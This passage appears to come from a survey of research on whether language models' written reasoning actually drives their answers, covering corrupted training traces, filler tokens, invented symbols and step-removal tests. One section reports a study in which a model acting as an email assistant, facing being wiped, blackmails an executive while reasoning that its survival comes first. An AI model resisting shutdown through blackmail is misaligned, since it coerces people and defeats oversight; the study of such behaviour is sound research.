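Puduppully and colleagues' explanation is based on the number of dependent steps. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas harder arithmetic problems need longer chains of calculation. A model may be able to handle a new layout within its forward passes but not a longer chain. This fits the theory of what transformers can do in one pass. It also fits the results of the model without traces, whose accuracy fell gradually from 94% on problems with seven operations to 58% with ten and 25% with fifteen. The explanation has not been tested. A direct test would give longer mazes to a model trained on swapped traces, but the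 maze study reports results on longer mazes only for correct traces.

It also leaves open why swapped traces did so much better than none on ordinary Wilson mazes. The model without traces may have learned badly because each plan gave it only a short list of moves to learn from. An A* trace adds thousands of tokens about which cells are neighbors and how far each is from the goal. Because all mazes share the same grid, a model can learn those facts equally well from a trace of the wrong maze. The swapped traces would then have helped the model learn during training rather than reason when it answered. In arithmetic, the model without traces was already at 87.6%, so traces had less room to help in this way. Training on traces and plans as separate examples would test this.

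An experiment in the appendix of the maze paper supports it. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times as large, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| No trace | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
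| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But training on plans alone improved it as much or more on every type of maze it could solve, so swapped traces no longer had an advantage over no traces. On depth-first mazes, correct traces were clearly better than both. The researchers note that Qwen may have been exposed to maze problems before and needed to learn only the answer format. That would also explain why swapped traces did not help more than plans alone.

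Extra computation could also explain why training on swapped traces helps. A maze trace can run to thousands of tokens, which gives the model far more forward passes than a few sentences would. If those passes help it process the maze in parallel, the content of the tokens might not matter. The swapping experiments can't separate this effect from the effect of extra training material, because a swapped trace adds both.

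The two tasks also differ in their answers. An arithmetic answer is a single number, so a model with a useless trace has to produce it in one step. A maze plan is a list of moves, and the model can use the moves it has already written to choose the next one, so the plan itself is a kind of step-by-step working. This could explain why models with invalid traces could still solve mazes, but not why the model with no trace did so badly.

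### Wrong traces in question answering

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar comparison on pretrained models that answer questions about a given text. One question was where Morus Hasratyan was employed while he worked for Haigazian University. According to the text, he worked for the university from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

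A correct trace names the type of question ("during") and quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace names a wrong type and quotes a wrong fact, but the correct answer still follows it. The researchers fine-tuned models on one kind of trace or the other, or on answers alone, using three collections of questions:

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
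| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on incorrect traces were more accurate than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and less accurate in the other four, including the one with the largest model. Bhambri and colleagues hypothesize that the models learn the structure of the traces and ignore their meaning.

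The task is a weak test of what traces contribute. Training on correct traces gave worse results than training without traces in five of the seven comparisons, so there was usually no benefit for wrong content to remove. Most of these questions need one or two facts from the text, which a model can find in a single pass. The incorrect traces also contained more relevant information than swapped ones. On the CoTemp questions, the two smaller models trained on incorrect traces still retrieved the relevant fact 57% and 74% of the time, by the researchers' scoring.

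The same paper compared how useful traces are with how readable people find them. Three of the four models tested were most accurate on the CoTemp questions after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning texts. But volunteers who read R1's texts rated them harder to follow than other volunteers rated the summaries, explanations or short correct traces.

### From small models to large ones

Small models trained from scratch are good for showing what is possible. Researchers know all the training data, can check every trace exactly, and can rule out that the model has seen the problems before. One such model that benefits from training on invalid traces is enough to refute the claim that transformers benefit only from valid ones.

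These experiments can't show how much a large pretrained model depends on its reasoning text. Unlike a maze model, a large pretrained model was trained on billions of sentences in which text like "so the total is 16" comes before a use of the number 16. No developer trains a commercial model on reasoning from unrelated problems, so little in its training would teach it to ignore its reasoning text. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to the most capable models.

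Experiments that fine-tune larger models on damaged reasoning come closer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ and altered them in various ways before training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was:

| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
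| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Different solutions, all with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps from other problems inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Many wrong numbers in the training text did the model little harm, and it learned nearly as much without the "wait" sentences that make R1's text look human. But training on reasoning from other problems left it worse than before any fine-tuning, the opposite of the result in the small maze models. Li and colleagues' summary that structure matters and content does not is too strong, because replacing every digit ruined the model, and inserting steps from elsewhere changes the content as well as the structure.

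Solutions with wrong answers also differ greatly from irrelevant ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained several models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

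After training on wrong solutions to a set of problems, a model with 4 billion parameters improved by 21.5 percentage points on those same problems, so it had not simply memorized the mistakes. Training on correct solutions improved it by 23.3 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly teaches models to organize what they already know into long, step-by-step solutions. One slip can make an answer wrong even when most of the steps are sound and relevant, so the model still had plenty of good reasoning to imitate.

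Mixing bad reasoning with good in the training data lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 12.0 and 12.8 points in two experiments when half of the training solutions had wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found that when correct solutions were scarce, adding five wrong solutions for each of 512 correct ones raised a small model's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. They kept all the correct solutions when they added wrong ones, which may explain some of the difference.

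A few errors in the training reasoning seem to do little damage. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), corrupting 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in the training data had no clear effect on Qwen3-4B. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) also found that models tolerate some noise but generalize worse as it increases, especially when both steps of a two-step problem contain errors.

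The probability of the training text under the model may matter as much as its correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on solutions written by language models, all with wrong final answers, can improve a model more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. The paper proposes that this happens because the model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would have written itself.

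## Reasoning replaced by filler or invented symbols

Reasoning text gives a model both content to read and extra forward passes. Researchers can remove the content but keep the extra passes by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The asterisks that GPT-4 wrote in place of decoded letters were a small version of this test.

### Dots in early models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of ellipses on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The strings varied in length, up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning texts the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any set, and it fell slightly on some.

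Only the algebra word problems give much evidence about whether filler can replace reasoning. On these, ordinary reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and the ellipses recovered none of that gain. On the other seven sets, reasoning added less than five points or lowered accuracy, so filler had hardly any benefit to reproduce.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) also found no benefit in models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Filler can in principle help because the model computes activations at every dot, which can draw on the question and be used when the answer begins. Dots therefore give a model room to calculate several things in parallel. A commenter on the post argued that filler should never help because a fixed, meaningless string contains no information about the question, which is true of the string but not of the activations.

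### A task that suits dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which this room would matter. In their main task, 3SUM, a model has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and wraps around at 10. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which counts as 0, and so do their second digits.

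One method is to add every pair and look for a third number that brings the sum to zero. Digits are added separately and carries are dropped, so 73 + 27 gives 90, and adding 10 gives 00. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs, and no pair's sum depends on another's, so each dot can handle one pair. One layer adds the two numbers, the next looks for a third that fits, and the answer position only has to check whether any dot found one. Without dots, the model has far fewer positions for checking the 220 possible triples.

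Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of twelve numbers, the model with dots got every answer right. A model without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, although it trained five times as long. Both kinds of model could learn the task for lists of six.

To test whether the model used the dots to compute its answer, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. An efficient method would need roughly that many, about one per pair, because the model had about twice as many dots as pairs.

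Models learned to use the dots only under special conditions. In the successful runs, half of the training examples contained the written pair sums and half contained dots. When the researchers trained models on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Models also failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs where the written examples had later steps that depended on the results of earlier ones. Most human reasoning in ordinary training text has this form, so Pfau and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

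In a second task, models had to undo a shift that was given only at the end of the list, then count the pairs that added up to zero. Here the filler repeated the input. Accuracy was 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither, so filler produced about 90% of the accuracy gain that written steps did.

That is close to the best case for filler. Serial problems, like the one with the shuffled cups, need written intermediate results because filler doesn't increase the number of steps a model can do in sequence. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the example of a simplified transformer deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If the transformer writes out its steps, the length of its reasoning text needs to grow only in proportion to the string's length, but if it writes dots, the length has to grow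 faster than any power of the string's length.

### Filler in current models

Newer models can benefit from filler without training on it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) found gains on multiple-choice questions for several open models, but the best filler differed between models. Even within one small model, periods worked best on general questions and line breaks on science questions. Padding tokens, which developers normally use to make texts the same length, badly hurt the performance of every model but one when more than 64 were added.

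*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer, in both the examples and the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

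| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
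| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. The model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, against its instructions. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining ones were probably to easier problems. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it got at least 98.5% right on both tasks without filler.

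Repeating the word "pause" as filler after a multiplication problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, but putting the same filler before the problem raised it by only 1.6. This makes sense if the model uses the filler to work on the problem, because the computation at each token can use only that token and the text before it. Not mentioning the filler in the instructions made no difference, so the model wasn't simply responding to a hint that it should try harder.

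The choice of filler mattered much more for some models than for others. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types, and almost all of them helped Opus 4.5, which did best with counting. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the types that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples tended to help most when it had ten. Lists of animals or fruits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 90.6% to zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length, so the drop had little to do with computation.

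Another experiment shows that filler can improve accuracy even when the model cannot use it to work on the question. The researchers blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading anything that came before them, so nothing computed there could involve the question. On multiplication without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with filler, and 60.7% with blocked filler. The filler may have helped by changing the distance between question and answer, or how the model spread its attention.

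Filler seemed to help Opus 4.5 with a second calculation. Baherwani and colleagues told it to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its accuracy on the problems it answered stayed the same. Filler gave almost no improvement on two harder rules.

### Reading the calculation from the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what open models compute at the filler positions. They used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on four tasks:

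- **One fact:** add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- **Two facts:** add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon.
- **Letters:** find one letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state.
- **Equations:** follow a chain of definitions with made-up variable names. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The intermediate value is 79 and the answer is 129.

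The models answered without written reasoning. These are the accuracies without filler and with a helpful amount of it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, leveled off, and then fell when there was a great deal of it. On the one-fact task, DeepSeek V3 did best with 100 to 500 filler items. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, but accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the main requirement for filler is that it not disrupt the model.

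With its written reasoning suppressed, Kimi K2.5, a newer model with reasoning training, also improved its accuracy on equations, from 31% to 46%. It could also produce the filler itself, but it followed the instruction to do so in only 71% of attempts.

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output step to show which tokens they already make likely. On the two-fact task, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

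The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. For each question, they collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions and gave the list to a Claude model, which saw neither the question nor the answer. One list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", which suggest boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93.

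When the models answered a question correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. The better of two Claude models interpreting the lists found the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. When given the list from a different question, Claude found the right values only about 1% of the time.

Some of that success came from Claude's ability to use clues. On the two-fact task, removing all the words from DeepSeek V3's lists lowered Claude's success rate from 82% to 36%. On the equations, where the variable names mean nothing, Claude did no better than reading off the top two numbers, which contained the intermediate value 82% of the time.

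A value can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To test whether the activations affected it, Brauer and colleagues paired one-fact questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question into the model's run on the other. The answer to the question they copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On equations, it typically rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of cases.

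With two facts, copying only the 12 of 53 dots where the first atomic number was most visible produced 93% of the shift that copying all 53 did. Copying the other 41 had little effect. The models therefore use what they compute at the dots, but complete switches were rare, which suggests that they also use other information.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Qwen3-235B became more accurate with filler that had no access to the question. The two studies used different models and tasks, and both mechanisms may be real. A rise in accuracy alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

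### How filler compares with written reasoning

Filler can substantially improve accuracy over answering immediately, but even its largest gains are small compared with those from written reasoning, as Baherwani and colleagues say of their own tasks. Even with filler, Opus 4.5 got 43% of the nested arithmetic problems wrong, though a few lines of working can solve one. On harder mathematics, Qwen3-32B lost most of its accuracy when He and colleagues replaced its reasoning with filler.

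A possible reason comes from Brauer and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek V3's activations on the equations in three conditions. Without filler, the value from each step appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the model more places to run its usual single-pass calculation, while writing lets it start the next step from a finished result. The comparison covers only one task, and the researchers present it as a visual summary rather than proof that the two methods differ.

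Extra computation can therefore explain only part of the benefit of reasoning text, mainly on short problems that a model can nearly solve in one pass.

### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

Unlike dots, reasoning text carries information that the model has chosen, but it is also fluent English. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) separated these two properties by training models to reason in 64 symbols that had never appeared in any text, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these symbols, in a sequence such as C, AE, F, A, BB, D.

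The symbols mean nothing at first, so the researchers used solutions written in words to give them a function. During part of the training, the model saw a problem, a written solution, a row of symbols and the answer. The researchers let the model use the solution when processing the symbols but not when predicting the answer, so any help from the solution had to pass through the activations at the symbols. The model then practiced writing symbols from the problem alone. After three rounds of this training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward symbol sequences that led to answers another model judged to be good.

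The main results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Average tokens, including the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Trained on answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Trained with identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Trained to reason in symbols | 90.8% | 144 |
| Trained to reason in words | 92.6% | 1,671 |

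In the paper's further tests, the model with symbols scored 90.6%. A gap of two points is about ten problems out of 500, and the model with symbols wrote less than a tenth as much. It can't have succeeded by imitating how people write out their working, because people have never written anything in these symbols.

The identical pause tokens took up about as much space but left the model worse than before. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the pause model was trained differently. A better comparison uses the same method throughout and varies the number of different symbols from 1 to 512. With only one symbol, the sequences for different problems can differ only in length. Accuracy rose as the vocabulary grew and leveled off at larger sizes, so the model benefited from being able to choose between symbols.

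The order of the symbols mattered too. Ramji and colleagues had each model write its reasoning, shuffled it, and then let the model answer. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8% with symbols and from 92.6% to 81.6% with words. Both models then scored close to the 82.4% that Qwen3-8B scored before the training. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models were unfamiliar with shuffled text. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the researchers shuffled individual symbols but moved whole lines of words, so each line still made sense.

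We would expect this if the symbols store information about the problem, as in the State over Tokens account. Nobody has worked out what they stand for, so the model could be storing intermediate results, a choice of method, or something else. During reinforcement learning, one symbol became much more common than the others, and the rest followed a pattern like words in a language, with a few used often and many rarely. The researchers see this as a sign that the model reuses concepts, but frequencies alone can't show that.

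The results on harder problems are less clear. On the 2025 AIME exam, the model scored 24.4% with symbols and 25.6% with words. But with symbols it still produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be symbols. Nearly all the rest must have been ordinary text in the answer, so the symbols did not replace written working.

Qwen3-8B could solve most of these problems with the symbols instead of English, but it learned to do so from solutions written in English. When the researchers skipped those solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model reached only 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than its starting score.

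## Changing or removing single steps of the reasoning

Replacing a whole reasoning text can show that the model's answer depends on it, but not which sentences matter. To find those sentences, researchers change or remove one step at a time and check whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues used two versions of this test in 2023. In one, called forced answering, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The reasoning changed the model's answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In the other version, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. For example, one problem asks what share of people own at least four televisions if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The answer is 7.2%, but when they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning,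 the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option.

### A score for every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed the True-Thinking Score, a measure for single reasoning steps. They treat each sentence as a step. Right after a step, they add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability of the answer the model gives after its complete reasoning. Then they edit the step and measure again. They raise or lower the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers.

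They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps edited as well:

necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step edited)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps edited, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps edited, step edited)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity is large if making only this step wrong makes the model less likely to give its final answer. Sufficiency is large if the step can lead the model to that answer even when everything before it is wrong. Because of the absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its final answer counts as much as one that pushes it toward that answer.

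Take 37 × 24 again. The model has written that 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, and the step to be scored is "740 + 148 = 888". Suppose the probability of answering 888 is as follows:

| | Step intact | Step edited |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Earlier steps edited | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Necessity is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08, because the model can mostly redo the addition from 740 and 148. Sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, because the step contains the right total even when the earlier numbers are wrong. The score is ½ (0.08 + 0.60) = 0.34.

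Few real steps score that high. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so Zhao and colleagues count them as decorative. The share was between 30% and 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on text that R1 had written, the average score on AIME problems was about 0.03, but 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

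Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations rather than remarks such as "let me think about this". High and low scores alternated throughout the texts, although later steps tended to score higher.

### Pruning

If low-scoring steps do nothing, a model should be able to answer correctly without them. Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from finished reasoning texts and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH until about half the steps were gone when they removed the lowest-scoring steps first, but accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring ones.

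This doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems with half the text. Later steps, which tend to score higher, often contain results that the model worked out in earlier ones. Once the text says "the total is 888", 740 and 148 can be deleted, but the model may have needed them to get to 888.

A further experiment gets around this problem. The researchers took 300 MATH solutions, removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B to write in this shorter way. It then had to produce its own reasoning without the missing kinds of steps:

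| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| On pruned solutions | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |
| On solutions the model wrote when prompted to be concise | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |

The paper describes the MATH result as a 66% reduction in length, but 488 is 67% of 732, so the reduction is one third. This is still good evidence that about a third of this model's text on MATH was dispensable. Training on concise solutions shortened the text about as much but lowered accuracy by nine points, which suggests that it matters which steps are removed.

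### Resampling a sentence

Forced answering is a poor test of how much a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" matters. The sentence can hardly change an answer the model must give immediately, but it may determine what the model does for the next fifty sentences.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model carry on. They go back to the point just before a sentence and have the model write 100 new continuations, each up to a final answer. They keep those in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their answers with the answers from 100 continuations that include the original sentence. If p is the distribution of answers without the sentence and q the distribution with it, the sentence's counterfactual importance is

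D = Σ p log (p / q)

which is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 40% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it. In bits, the importance is 0.4 log₂ (0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log₂ (0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.08.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for an answer of 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. In the 13th sentence the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430 and used that to calculate the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at the 13th sentence. Forced answering did not show a rise there, because the model didn't finish the conversion until about 20 sentences later.

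The same difference appeared across all 20 reasoning texts in the study, which came from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and averaged 144 sentences. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answering, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked were the most important with resampling.

The two methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model computing 37 × 24 has just written "37 × 20 = 740". Changing 740 to 750 has a large effect if the model uses that number. If the model resamples the sentence instead, it will almost always write 740 again, or start with 37 × 4 and get to 740 a little later. It then answers 888 every time, so the sentence's counterfactual importance is about zero even though the answer depends on the number 740. A planning sentence has no number to edit, but resampling it has a large effect on everything that follows.

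Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to a sentence from all later tokens and measured how much the probabilities of those tokens changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling. The average rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Their results can't be used to estimate how much reasoning text has no effect on the answer, because they chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of plan can affect the answer most. They also left out everything after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is where most of the unnecessary checking would probably occur.

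### Content that comes back

When a researcher removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same content again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the text, and counted the rounds this took. In their fictional scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that a company executive will wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmails him.

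Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, usually within one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had a much larger effect. All types of sentences had looked about equally important before the researchers excluded texts in which the removed content had reappeared.

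They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning texts had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. The researchers conclude that tests using sentences from outside the model underestimate how much the text matters, because models often ignore or quickly overwrite such sentences.

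That conclusion applies less clearly to mathematics, where most of the evidence for decorative steps comes from. On MATH problems, 32% of the model's own replacement sentences had no effect on the text right after them, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

### Following an error onward

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined editing with continuation. They took problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. A Claude model then judged whether Gemma had silently ignored the error, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer:

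| Problems | Accuracy before the edit | Ignored | Corrected | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable, because whether an answer was wrong didn't depend on the judge's instructions. The share of right answers that the judge attributed to ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded those instructions.

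Errors led to wrong answers more often on harder problems. The edits to the reasoning on GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while those on the harder problems inserted false statements, so Jia and Mu also swapped the two kinds of edit. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

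In their statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. This probably understates the effect of the kind of edit. On the three most computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one of which was that same arithmetic, false statements led to wrong answers only 19% to 24% of the time. A model adding up a long expression can easily ignore a statement that the answer is obvious, but it can't easily detect that an intermediate result is off by five.

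### Sixteen models compared

These tests need either the model's probabilities or the ability to restart it in the middle of its text, which developers of commercial models often don't provide. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simpler test that works on almost any model. They asked 16 models to think step by step, then showed each model the question again with its own reasoning, but with some sentences removed. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the same answer when the model sees only the question and that step. The table gives both percentages for some of the models.

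| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
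| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The film review task was to decide whether a review is positive or negative. A capable model can do that without any reasoning, and the model could reread the review in every test. GPT-5.4's figures in the first two columns therefore mostly show that the task was easy.

The high scores are harder to explain. The task has only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would match its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that many of its replies had no answer the scoring program could read. If so, its necessity score is too high, because a missing answer counts as a changed one. Basu and Chakraborty had already found an error of this kind on another task, where correcting the program lowered Claude's necessity score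 from 73% to 3.5%.

The R1-Distill scores on GSM8K are also hard to reconcile with those in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct solutions off after each step, forced the model to answer, and recorded the earliest point at which the answer was right. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 5.5 steps for GSM8K problems but needed only the first 1.5, so deleting a later step should rarely change the answer. The two studies used models of different sizes, but it may matter more that Zhai and colleagues interrupted the model within its own reasoning, while Basu and Chakraborty pasted the remaining sentences into a new prompt.

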